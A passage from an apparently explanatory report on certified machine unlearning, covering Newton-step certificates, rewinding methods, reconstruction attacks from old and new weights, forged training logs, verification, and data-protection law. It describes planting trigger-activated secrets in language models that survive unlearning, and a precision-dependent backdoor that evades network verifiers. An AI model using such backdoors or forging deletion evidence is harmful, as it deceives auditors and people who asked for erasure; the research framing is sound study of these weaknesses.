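$$4-\frac{6}{3}=2$$

This is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, exactly what retraining would give. With many weights, the gradient is a vector and the second derivatives form a matrix, called the Hessian, which the method has to invert.

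Newton's method fits a parabola to the loss and moves to the parabola's lowest point. In least-squares regression the loss is already a parabola, so one step reaches the exact minimum. The certificate therefore has ε = 0 and needs no noise.

Because the loss in logistic regression is not quadratic, one Newton step only approximates retraining. Suppose a hospital has data on ten patients, five of them with pneumothorax, and a model with one weight w that gives everyone the same probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The best w is 0. If the hospital deletes one healthy patient, retraining gives w = 0.2231 and a Newton step gives w = 0.2222. After the Newton step, the gradient has a size of about 0.002, while after retraining it would be zero. If the hospital deletes four healthy patients at once, retraining gives w = 1.61, but one Newton step reaches only 1.33 and leaves a gradient of size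 0.25.

### Hiding the remaining gradient

Guo and colleagues hide this gradient with noise that the hospital adds during training:

1. Draw a random vector b, add the term b·w to the training loss, and find the weights that minimise the total.
2. When a patient asks for deletion, take one Newton step on the loss of the remaining records.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the remaining gradient and add it to a running total.
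4. If the total would exceed a fixed budget, discard the step and retrain from scratch with a new b.

The random term works because the gradient of b·w is b. If the Newton step leaves a gradient u, the released weights are exactly those that retraining would have produced with b − u in place of b. The observer doesn't know b, so as long as u is small compared with the spread of b, the values b and b − u are almost equally likely, and the observer can't reliably tell which procedure produced the weights.

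If each entry of b is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the budget is σε/c, where c depends on δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 0.23σ. In the example with ten patients, σ = 0.1 would give a budget of 0.023. That is enough for the single deletion but not for the batch of four, so the hospital would have to retrain to delete the batch.

### What keeps the error small

For one deletion from n records, Guo and colleagues prove that the remaining gradient is at most

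$$\frac{4\gamma C^{2}}{\lambda^{2}(n-1)}$$

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and has a single minimum. The smoothness constant γ limits how fast the curvature can change, and C limits the size of the loss gradient from any single record. The input vectors must have length at most 1. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is ¼, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With a million records, the bound is about 0.01 if λ = 0.01, and about 100 if λ = 0.0001.

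The proof also assumes that training reached the exact minimum. If a hospital stops training early, the gradient isn't zero when unlearning begins, and the hospital has to include that error in its calculation.

An operator can compute a much tighter bound from the actual data. On handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the one given by the formula above, though still well above the true gradient. Removing oddly shaped digits changed the weights most. By the same logic, removing a patient with an unusual X-ray would use more of the budget than removing a typical patient.

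The largest test used a million photographs of scenes, with ε = 1. Ordinary training gave 88.6 per cent accuracy. A model that could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining gave 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

The certificate covers only the final linear layer. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had already turned the photographs into embeddings, and the certificate assumes that this network is public and fixed. That assumption is suitable for a hospital that trains a linear classifier on embeddings from another organization's network, provided that network wasn't trained on the hospital's patients. If it was, the network may still depend on the deleted X-ray.

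An operator without a network trained on public data can train the earlier layers under differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record during training. Those layers need no deletion step, but their ε is added to the ε of the last layer. On photographs of house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, this combination was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 22.7 per cent when the whole network was differentially private.

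### As many weights as records

The bound assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the number of records n, because Guo and colleagues multiply λ by n in the loss. This is reasonable with few weights and many records. When the number of weights p is comparable to n, the data add only a little curvature in each direction in weight space, and a penalty that grew with n would outweigh it. Statisticians therefore keep the total penalty fixed, which means setting λ to about 1/n. The bound for logistic regression then grows roughly in proportion to n instead of shrinking.

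Two papers with overlapping authors reach different conclusions about how many Newton steps are needed in this setting. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, conclude that one step is insufficient even for a single deletion, but two are enough. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, prove that one is enough.

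The two papers disagree because they add different kinds of noise to the weights after the Newton step. Suppose the model has p weights and the error to be hidden has length r. Zou and colleagues use a definition with ε alone and no δ, so they need Laplace-type noise, which has a typical length of pr/ε. Pandey and colleagues use normally distributed noise, which has a typical length of √p·r/ε. For 5,000 weights, the Laplace-type noise is about 71 times as long. After one step, r shrinks like 1/√n, which is fast enough to offset the length of the normally distributed noise but not the Laplace-type noise. A second step makes r small enough for either.

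Pandey and colleagues also give a different guarantee, under which telling the two procedures apart is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal variable with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean ε. At ε = 1, an observer starting from even odds can guess correctly at most 69 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent under the definition with ε alone. But the observer can learn more from rare outcomes. One who wrongly reports a deletion in only 0.1 per cent of cases without one could detect up to 1.8 per cent of real deletions, compared with 0.27 per cent under the other definition.

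The simulations agree with both theorems. Pandey and colleagues ran logistic regression with equal numbers of weights and records at ε = 0.75, and measured the difference in loss on new data between the unlearned model and a retrained one. With one step, this difference fell about threefold under normal noise as the numbers grew from 500 to 5,000, but hardly changed under Laplace noise. At ε = 0.1, Zou and colleagues found that two steps needed far less noise than one.

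So a hospital whose model has as many weights as there are patients can use one step if it accepts the second kind of promise, but it must also accept assumptions that Guo and colleagues didn't need. Both newer theorems require records drawn independently from a well-behaved distribution, and both allow the guarantee to fail on a small share of possible datasets. The theorem for one step also requires the number of simultaneous deletions to grow more slowly than the fourth root of n. Zou and colleagues set the noise in their tests by measuring the largest error over a random sample of deletions and scaling it up. Measuring that error requires retraining models, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary, and it gives an estimate of the error instead of a proven limit.

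### Deep networks with a Newton step

A deep network's loss curves downwards in some places, and there a Newton step can move towards a maximum. In 2024 Binchi Zhang and colleagues published a method for deep networks, the constrained Newton step, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the step is computed as if the loss curved upwards in all of them. The method also keeps the length of the weight vector at or below a fixed limit C.

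Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, quote the resulting limit on the distance between the unlearned and the retrained weights. Its first term is

$$\frac{2C(MC+\lambda)+G}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}}$$

where M limits how fast the curvature changes, G is a gradient that training left behind, and λ_min is the smallest curvature. The other terms are positive. If λ_min is zero or negative, as it can be in a deep network, this term alone is at least 2C. Yet two weight vectors of length at most C can never be more than 2C apart. A hospital that left the weights alone would have an equally good limit, so the theorem gives no evidence that the Newton step helps.

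The noise has to be large enough to mask that distance. In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) tested the method on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, and set C to 21, which makes the distance limit at least 42. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard formula requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 180 to every weight, in a network whose weight vector is no longer than 21. Mu and Klabjan's main comparison used a standard deviation of 0.01. At that noise level, a distance limit of 42 gives an ε of nearly nine million. The true distance may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

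### Rewinding and noisy training

Mu and Klabjan's own method does not use the Hessian. The operator trains by gradient descent for T steps and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. After a deletion request, the operator returns to the checkpoint, trains for K steps without the deleted records and adds Gaussian noise to the resulting model. The operator also adds noise to the original model before anyone uses it.

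The proof follows two training runs, one with the deleted records and one without, and limits how far they can drift apart. It assumes that no record's gradient exceeds a limit and that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. It doesn't need a convex loss. When the deleted share is small, the required noise is proportional to

$$(1+\eta L)^{T}-(1+\eta L)^{K}$$

where η is the step size. With K = T the operator retrains completely and needs no noise. But if ηL is 0.01 and T is 1,000, repeating the last 500 steps reduces the noise by less than 1 per cent, and repeating 900 reduces it by only 37 per cent. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that the noise falls very slowly with more rewinding.

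ResNet-18 was trained to classify the gender of 100 celebrities from photographs, and all the images of a few of them were then deleted. The table gives results with noise of 0.01. Hessian-free unlearning, another certified method, stores information about each record during training.

| Method | Test AUROC before | Test AUROC after | Training time | Deletion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind-to-Delete, repeating 19% of training | 0.984 | 0.956 | 4.57 hours | 0.91 hours |
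| Constrained Newton step | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.58 hours | 0.32 hours |
| Hessian-free unlearning | 0.974 | 0.965 | 4.23 days | under a minute |
| Full retraining without noise | 0.984 | 0.984 | 4.57 hours | 4.57 hours |

The constrained Newton step lost the least accuracy, but equal noise doesn't mean equal ε, so the table can't show which method is most accurate for a given guarantee. Every certified method Mu and Klabjan compared reached reasonable accuracy only at very high ε. They write that ε then serves as a relative setting without a specific theoretical meaning. On a smaller network for hospital stays with three hidden layers, noise of 0.01 left the AUROC at about 0.73.

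The theorem covers gradient descent on the full dataset with a constant step size, but their experiments used large batches and estimated L and the gradient limit from samples. They acknowledge that this makes the level of certification imprecise. The theorem doesn't cover training with Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes.

Another option is to add noise at every training step. Mu and Klabjan left one such method, Langevin unlearning, out of their tests because its inventors had written that their bound for non-convex losses was too loose for practical use. At ICML 2025, Anastasia Koloskova and colleagues proposed noisy fine-tuning, which continues training on the remaining records with added noise. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the loss. It clips vectors that exceed a set length, so the operator enforces the limits the proof needs instead of estimating them.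 However, clipping and noise both interfere with learning.

### When many similar people ask for deletion

Deletion requests can come in clusters, for instance from one country after a new privacy law. Guo and Cao argue that existing Newton methods implicitly rely on deletions being random and fail when they aren't.

In the example with ten patients, deleting four healthy patients moved the best weight from 0 to 1.61, and the Newton step fell well short of the new value. Deleting two healthy and two sick patients instead would have left the best weight at 0, and the step would have been exact. In general, the error of a single step can grow with the square of the distance between the old optimum and the new one, and a biased batch moves the optimum further than a balanced one.

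Guo and Cao deleted 8,000 training images, mostly from two of the ten classes. They compared each unlearned network with a retrained one by F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100. The constrained Newton step scored 9.28 points below retraining on CIFAR-10 and 11.20 below on house numbers with ResNet-18. Their own method takes several shorter Newton steps, each restricted to a region where the parabola should fit well. It reduced the gaps to 3.15 and 4.09 points but took more than three times as long. They give no ε for these results, so part of the difference could come from the strength of the guarantee.

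A biased batch doesn't invalidate the certificate of Guo and colleagues, because its definition covers every record in every dataset. Such a batch uses up the budget sooner or forces the operator to add more noise, which reduces accuracy or increases computing time. The patient's guarantee is at risk only if the operator sets the noise using an error estimate that holds for typical deletions. Guo and Cao's method also carries some of this risk, because it estimates the smoothness constant from a few calculations near the current weights.

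### How far this reaches towards language models

Guo and colleagues also applied their certificate to a linear classifier that recognises positive film reviews from the embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Each deletion took 0.07 seconds instead of 61.5. As with the photographs, the certificate covers the reviews used to train the classifier but not the text used to train RoBERTa.

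Extending certified unlearning to all of a model's weights is much harder. The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10^19 entries, too many to store or invert. Methods that use only gradients avoid this problem, but the amount of noise they add still depends on bounds that are loose even for ResNet-18. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting and scaling to billions of weights among the open challenges.

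Researchers therefore judge unlearning in language models mostly by tests. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) compares eleven methods on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. It tests how well each method forgets the requested data, how much other knowledge it keeps, how much it leaks about the deletion, and whether the provider can show that the deletion took place. For the last test, the provider checks whether unlearning lowered the probability the model assigns to the deleted text, relative to text that was meant to stay. No method passed all four tests.

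Tiwary and colleagues then added two stages. In the first, they trained the model to widen the difference in likelihood where it was too small. In the second, the original model drafts an answer to the user's question, and the system rejects the draft if the two models' likelihoods for it differ too much. On the 8-billion-weight model, average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge rose from about 0.75 to 0.90. But the original model, trained on the deleted data, still runs behind the filter. Users may never see the deleted text, but anyone who obtained the provider's files would have the old weights, which certified unlearning is meant to prevent.

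## What does a correct unlearning certificate leave open?

Suppose the hospital's classifier meets every condition of the theorem, and the hospital deletes a patient's X-ray with a small ε. The certificate limits what anyone can learn about the deletion from the new weights alone. It doesn't cover an observer who kept the old weights, and it isn't evidence that the hospital ran the procedure.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

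In the earlier example, deleting the 10 from the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 changed the model from 4 to 2, exactly as retraining would. But anyone who knows both numbers, and how many records each came from, can calculate

$$4\times4-3\times2=10$$

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, did the same to larger models. Their attacker has the weights before and after one deletion and some public data from the same population, but none of the training records. For linear regression, let β⁺ be the old weights, β⁻ the new ones, x the deleted input and y its correct answer. If C is the matrix of sums of squares and products of the training inputs, then

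$$C(\beta^{+}-\beta^{-})=(y-x\cdot\beta^{-})\,x$$

The right-hand side is the deleted input multiplied by a single number, the new model's error on it. Suppose a model predicts y from one measurement m, and the training records (m, y) are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7). Deleting the last record changes the fitted line from y = 2.2m − 0.8 to y = m. The input for each record is (m, 1), where the 1 goes with the constant term, so the attacker calculates

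$$\begin{pmatrix}14&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.2\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}12\\4\end{pmatrix}=4\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of every input is 1, so the multiplier must be 4 and the deleted measurement must be 3. The new model predicts 3 for that measurement and is wrong by 4, so the correct answer was 7.

A real attacker doesn't know C but can estimate it from public data. Bertran and colleagues tried this on models that predict income from 2018 census survey data for three American states, and reconstructed the deleted people's records almost perfectly when the model was a linear regression. On the same survey data, a leading attack for detecting whether someone was in the training set did little better than guessing when it had only one linear model, so the model was fairly safe before anyone's data was deleted.

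Logistic regression has no such exact formula, so the attack approximates the update with a Newton step. The reconstructions were less accurate, but many still closely resembled the deleted records. The attack also recovered recognisable pictures from three standard image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

The hospital trains a linear classifier on embeddings from a fixed public network. The attack on this type of model first recovers the embedding, then searches for an image that would produce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this with random features instead of a deep network, so it isn't clear how well the attack would recover an X-ray. The embedding alone might expose medical information, because an unedited embedding can reveal a chest tube.

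More accurate deletion doesn't help, because Bertran and colleagues retrained every model from scratch. The noise in Guo and colleagues' certificate doesn't help much either. The hospital draws the random vector b once, before training, and the models before and after deletion both contain it. To delete a record, the hospital changes the weights by exactly one Newton step computed from that record, so the difference between the two models contains no added noise.

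Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, though they didn't test it. Suppose the hospital publishes the average of 10,000 values between 0 and 10, with ε = 1. It would have to add noise with a typical size of about 0.001, which hardly affects the average. But the attacker has to multiply each average by the number of records, which turns the noise into an error of about 10, as large as the range of possible values.

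If the hospital trains each model separately under differential privacy, a patient who leaves has influenced only the first model, and their exposure stays at ε. A patient who stays has influenced both, and the simplest accounting rule puts their exposure at 2ε. After ten updates it is 11ε, so other people's deletions weaken the privacy guarantee for those who remain. Training this way also makes a separate deletion step unnecessary, but it lowers accuracy.

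### Choosing what to delete after seeing the model

People often ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers demonstrating a privacy attack on a minority group, whose members then ask a company to remove their data. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that many deletion proofs instead assume that requests are independent of the random choices made in training.

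"Adaptive Machine Unlearning" shows what can go wrong with SISA. SISA divides the records at random into groups called shards, trains a separate model on each shard and lets the models vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model for its shard. If people fix their deletion requests in advance, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining.

Suppose the data contain two copies of every record, split at random among three shards. Each model memorises its own shard and gives a dummy answer to everything else. The majority vote is right about a record only if its two copies landed in different shards, which happens two thirds of the time. If people delete exactly the records that the vote gets right, only pairs that share a shard remain, and the vote is wrong about all of them. Full retraining would shuffle the remaining records again, and the new vote would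 be right about roughly two thirds of them. Anyone can tell these outcomes apart, so no useful guarantee holds, even though the operator followed the procedure perfectly.

Gupta and colleagues fix this by hiding the random choices. If the published answers reveal little about which record is in which shard, then requests based on those answers can't depend much on the shards either. Their theorem extends a guarantee from fixed to adaptive requests, provided that the published answers are differentially private with respect to the shard assignment. They don't need to be private with respect to the training data. With k shards and a privacy level of ε for the assignment, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order ε²k, plus a term that depends on δ. In practice, the operator adds noise to the votes, tracks how much the answers have revealed and retrains everything with new shards when the total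 reaches a set limit.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in the theorem are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments on three image collections, modest noise defeated their own attack and reduced accuracy slightly, but the theorem didn't apply at that noise level.

They list the method of Guo and colleagues as already safe from this problem because they class it with methods that draw their noise after the request. But in the version described here, the hospital draws b before training and keeps it. Suppose patients ask for deletion only if a certain weight comes out above its median over possible training runs. If one deletion hardly moves the weight, it will almost always stay above that median. After retraining with a new b, it would be above the median only about half the time. The probabilities differ by a factor of about two, which breaks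 any guarantee with ε well below 0.69 and a small δ. Adding fresh noise after each request would avoid this.

Adaptive requests can also damage a model even when the deletion is flawless. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining from scratch each time. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent after random deletions and 81.6 per cent after deleting the pictures that an initial estimate ranked as most valuable. When they recalculated the ranking after every batch, accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent. This is close to a worst case, because choosing those deletions required knowing the entire training set. In a version where each person knew only their own record, the deletions did less damage than random ones.

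Unlearning can also harm people who don't ask for deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a company that lets people try a language model and request deletion of their data before it publishes the weights. Bob finds that the model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together, and the published model repeats Bob's information. Bob has no certificate because the company deleted none of his data.

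### Can an outsider check that the deletion happened?

A patient who receives a certificate has to trust that the hospital ran the certified procedure. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no one can prove this from the finished weights, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Most networks learn from small batches of records. Suppose the records are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and one training step uses the batch {1, 5}, which pulls the model towards the batch's average, 3. The batch {2, 4} has the same average, so it would change the model in exactly the same way. If the person behind record 5 asks for deletion, a dishonest operator can leave the weights unchanged and write a training log with {2, 4} in place of {1, 5}. An inspector who repeats each logged step will get the logged weights and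 find no use of record 5. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. With real data the match is only approximate, but it can still pass because inspectors have to tolerate small rounding differences between machines.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning should not be defined by comparing weights. This is a serious objection to any method judged by how close one finished model is to a retrained one, but it does not refute the (ε, δ) definition, which compares procedures. They accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, though someone still has to verify that the operator used the certified algorithm.

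*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of check on providers who claim to have retrained. In one, data owners plant marked records in advance and test whether the model still responds to them after deletion. In the other, an inspector repeats the logged retraining steps. A dishonest provider could pass both by retraining only on the remaining records but choosing batches whose effect on the model resembles that of the deleted records. The log is then accurate, but the model keeps much of what it learned from the deleted data.

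Later work suggests that forging is harder than it first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks don't reproduce the training steps closely enough, so an inspector can easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data. These results weaken Thudi and colleagues' argument more than Zhang and colleagues', because the provider in the latter does retrain and so doesn't need an exact match.

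Cryptographers can also replace the inspector with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. *ZK-APEX* (2025) argues that earlier proofs of this kind are impractical because they require full retraining, and that providers can still choose convenient batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two published ways of doing this. But even a perfect proof about the new model doesn't show that the provider destroyed its copies of the old one.

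Outsiders who can only query a model are even less able to verify unlearning. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) constructs attacks that make a model produce the outputs expected after unlearning. These attacks exploit the assumption that such outputs reflect a change inside the model. A reliable signal would create a privacy risk because, as Tiwary and colleagues note, evidence that lets an auditor confirm a deletion can also reveal to an attacker that the data was once in the training set.

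An auditor with more access can at least expose false claims. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) randomly choose half of a pool of candidate batches, train a model with that half, unlearn those batches, and then guess from the result which ones they had used. Successful guesses put a lower bound on ε. With 200 batches, for example, an auditor who identified the entire chosen half in 50% of trials would show that ε is at least about 68, ignoring sampling error.

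On CIFAR-100 images and Shakespeare's text, unlearning methods without a proof often had lower limits above 50 or 60, a level at which the guarantee is worthless. The limits for two certified methods, Rewind-to-Delete and noisy fine-tuning, were very small and consistent with their certificates. A low limit doesn't confirm a certificate, though, since a better attack might raise it, and the main test covers only δ = 0. The auditor also has to rerun training and unlearning many times, so the hospital could use the audit to choose an algorithm, but a patient couldn't use it to check one deletion.

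### Deleting a record and removing a fact

If two documents in a training set contain a patient's phone number and the operator deletes only one, retraining from scratch achieves ε = 0, but the retrained model may still reveal the number. The theorem still holds because the comparison model was also trained on the remaining document.

Even if every copy of the deleted data were found and removed, a model might still produce the same information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing training data from suppressing outputs, and argues that neither can replace the other. A model might generate a deleted phone number from what it learned about other numbers. It might also infer someone's health from the records of similar people, once a user supplies that person's address and age. The paper's clearest example is CommonCanvas,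 an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because its training data include photographs of the character that people took and shared themselves.

A verifier that tests only outputs can report that a model has forgotten information it still retains. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes planting two secrets in language models, one as ordinary repeated text and one that appears only after a special trigger. The researchers then ran standard unlearning methods, which carry no certificate, until a verifier reported both secrets forgotten. The extraction rate for the ordinary secret fell from 0.92 to 0.02 on one model and from 0.83 to 0.12 on another. The triggered secret still came out every time in three of four combinations of model and method, and at a rate of 0.81 in the fourth.

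Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals demand that companies erase their personal data, with exceptions such as legal obligations and some research. Bogen and colleagues write that it is still an open question whether this right covers trained models as well as training data, though machine-learning researchers often assume that it does. They consider it extreme to read the law as meaning that one request could force a company to delete a whole model. The UK's data-protection regulator warned in 2020 draft guidance, quoted by Gupta and colleagues, that erasure might not be possible without retraining or deleting the model.

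| | Certified unlearning | Data-protection law |
|---|---|---|
| What has to go | The training records on a list | A person's data, with exceptions |
| Does it reach the model? | Yes, the weights | Disputed |
| How complete must it be? | Within ε and δ | No such number; some laws excuse disproportionate effort |
| Facts inferred from other people's data | Not covered | In California, personal information if used to build a profile |

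A certificate can therefore be more than the law requires or less. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to keep certain search results about a person from users in EU countries, but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Suppressing outputs can satisfy a ruling like that, so a certificate about weights would be irrelevant. But if a patient objects only that the hospital used an X-ray without consent, removing that X-ray's influence may be enough. Bogen and colleagues suggest that later inferences about the person might then be acceptable, as long as they rest on data that others properly agreed to share.

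In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) take a stricter view of what erasure is for, arguing that privacy law protects people's control over how others represent and remember them. A model that matches a retrained one can still contain patterns that help to identify the person, which frustrates that purpose even if the company has met its formal duty. They would keep unlearning as a partial remedy, alongside collecting less data, differential privacy and outside oversight. They recommend exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, which leave a record that a company can defend in an audit, and lighter output filters for everyday use. But a filter may need to store the details it blocks, and the hospital could then have to keep the information that the patient asked it to erase.

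## Where have guarantees been cited beyond their conditions?

Most people first read about a guarantee in a summary, such as an abstract, an announcement or a program's documentation. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission is not a fault in itself. Whether it is one depends on who made the claim, which condition is missing, whether the same source states that condition elsewhere, and whether anyone was harmed. Five cases from erasure, robustness and unlearning are specific enough to check on these points.

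### Classifiers that were supposed to be blind

Ravfogel and colleagues list four papers from 2020 to 2022, two with Ravfogel as first author, that relied on the same inference. All four rest on the stated or unstated assumption that once a linear eraser has removed gender from the embeddings, a classifier trained on them will be "oblivious to the target concept". Two of the papers also implied that an additional linear layer, such as the one a language model uses to choose its next word, could not recover the information because that layer is linear.

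The main unmet condition is that the classifier must have only two labels, but a language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens.

The people who cited these guarantees beyond their conditions were specialists writing about their own tools, and some later found the error and published a correction.

### "Mindwipe"

The announcement of LEACE opened with a question about whether readers had ever wanted to "mindwipe an LLM" (large language model). The next sentence described the method as provably erasing all "linearly-encoded information" about a concept from a network's activations. Readers who know what "linearly" excludes would learn the main condition from that sentence. The paper's title also includes the word "linear".

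The claim in the next sentence, that LEACE works surgically with "minimal damage to other concepts", is harder to defend. The theorem proves only that LEACE minimises the squared change to the vectors, and erasing part of speech from every layer harmed most of the Pythia models more than losing that one concept should have.

Readers welcomed the method as progress for AI safety and AI ethics. One thought it applied only to language models and hoped researchers would extend it. Someone replied that it had never been specific to language models, and that more work was needed to see how well it could steer a network's behaviour in practice.

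### A reduction to supervised learning

Cohen and colleagues end their paper by writing that smoothing reduces "adversarially robust classification to the comparably solved domain of supervised learning", without specifying a norm or a radius. They do specify the norm in the abstract, and one paragraph before the closing claim they write that the set of changes their theorem covers is "precisely an ℓ2 ball".

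Anyone who can train a base classifier to recognise noisy images gets robustness certificates for the smoothed classifier. Calling the recognition of noisy images "comparably solved" is fair when the certificates cover small ℓ2 changes but optimistic when they cover large ones, because larger radii require more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. With noise of σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier correctly classified about 67 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs. With σ = 1, which allows larger radii, it correctly classified about 44 per cent, and only 12 per cent of predictions were both correct and certified at a radius of 3.

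A specialist would assume the sentence refers to a norm, because most research on adversarial examples uses one. But the sentence could mislead someone who reads only the paper's conclusion and worries about rotated images or stickers on stop signs.

### "Sound under floating point arithmetic"

The *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* is a free program from ETH Zurich for verifying neural networks. Its public page describes it as "sound under floating point arithmetic", apart from a solver that two of its analyses use. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write that they know of no verifier that is sound when the order of additions can vary from run to run, "despite explicit claims" of this stronger guarantee. For those claims they cite ERAN's user manual.

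The phrase on the public page could refer to theoretical soundness, which concerns exact arithmetic, or to practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. Szász and colleagues accept that ERAN's basic analyses are theoretically sound but reject the claim that they are practically sound. To test practical soundness, they planted a backdoor in a digit classifier that took effect only in 32-bit arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. ERAN's analyses, running in 64-bit arithmetic, missed the backdoor, as did every other verifier in the test.

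The guarantee also requires the verifier and the deployed network to use the same precision and order of operations. The public page states the exception for the solver but omits this condition. Szász and colleagues designed their networks to fail, and they offered no practically sound verifier. Murray has since made some progress towards one.

ERAN's output is easier to misread than its description. The user's command names the network, the analysis and the largest permitted change to the image, for example 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The program then prints "Verified safe" for each image on which it can prove robustness. The conditions are in the command, so an engineer who copies only the results into a report leaves them out. ERAN also checks the network's answer for each test image against the label first, so in its own tests "safe" implies that the answer was correct, but a new X-ray has no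 label, so a proof of robustness would not imply a correct answer.

### Formal guarantees and legal compliance

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) says that unlearning methods without formal guarantees "fall short of legal compliance with the right to be forgotten". It also says that the law requires less than removing a record's influence from the model, because anonymised data no longer counts as personal data under the GDPR. Both statements can be true only if the law requires a formal guarantee of anonymity. But the law sets no value of ε and may not apply to trained models at all.

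Their own method first disguises the training data. One version shuffles attributes among groups of at least 30 similar records, so that someone with outside information can link a person to the right record with probability at most 1/30. The other adds noise to satisfy differential privacy. The operator trains a base model on the disguised data, then trains it briefly on the real data and deploys the result. When a patient asks for deletion, the operator discards the deployed model, returns to the base model and trains it briefly on everyone else's real data.

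Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note that 1/30 is well below 0.09, the limit that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend for clinical data. Official numbers are rare in this field, but this one is a recommendation about data and doesn't specify what a company has to do to a trained model.

The paper promises "unequivocal privacy guarantees" for the deleted records and then states two conditions, more candidly than many other papers do. The attacker must not have the model used before the deletion, and must not know of any link between the deleted records and the remaining ones. The paper adds that most work on unlearning makes the second assumption without stating it.

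The theorem's procedure adds noise to every attribute, but the experiments protected every attribute "except the class attribute", the one the model learns to predict. In one of the four datasets, that attribute is whether the patient has heart disease. The result labelled ε = 1 therefore doesn't cover a deleted patient's diagnosis, which is probably what the patient would most like to hide. The paper states the exception in its description of the experiments, so a reader who looks only at the results would miss it.

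### Who made the claims, and was anyone harmed?

None of the five cases involves an outsider misreading someone else's theorem. The LEACE announcement and the conclusion by Cohen and colleagues are loose summaries by authors who state the main condition nearby. The statement on ERAN's public page is fair if "sound" refers to the exact network, but ERAN's manual overstates the guarantee if Szász and colleagues describe it correctly. The other two are mistakes by specialists. The erasure papers contain a false inference about classifiers, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues drew a legal conclusion that their mathematics can't support. Five cases are too few to show how common each kind of error is.

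The sources for these cases describe no deployment where someone relied on the broader claim and came to harm. This is only weak evidence that such claims are harmless, because if a hospital's classifier failed on an altered X-ray, nobody would have much reason to trace the failure to a sentence in a paper.

Cullen and colleagues give the main argument for expecting harm. They think certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security", because the word "certified" suggests an absolute improvement. An operator who believes a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures, and an attacker could exploit that confidence. This argument is plausible, and it is based on the wording of the claims and on what certificates prove.

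The closest documented case in a widely used product comes from differential privacy, which relies on the same ε as certified unlearning. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, report that Apple collected user data under differential privacy without at first publishing ε. Researchers reverse-engineered the software on Mac computers and found the privacy loss "significantly higher than what is commonly considered reasonable in academic literature". Apple's guarantee could be true at any ε, but nobody could tell how much protection it gave without knowing the value. One of the inventors of differential privacy has since called for a public register of the ε values companies use.

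Cryptographers have found a similar problem when engineers transfer guarantees from one kind of system to another. *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything* (2026), a talk at the Real World Crypto conference, examined two schemes for searching encrypted files. Their designers claimed strong privacy because the pattern of files a search touches satisfies differential privacy. According to the talk, such a guarantee may not match what users need to keep secret.

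### Do people misunderstand formal guarantees?

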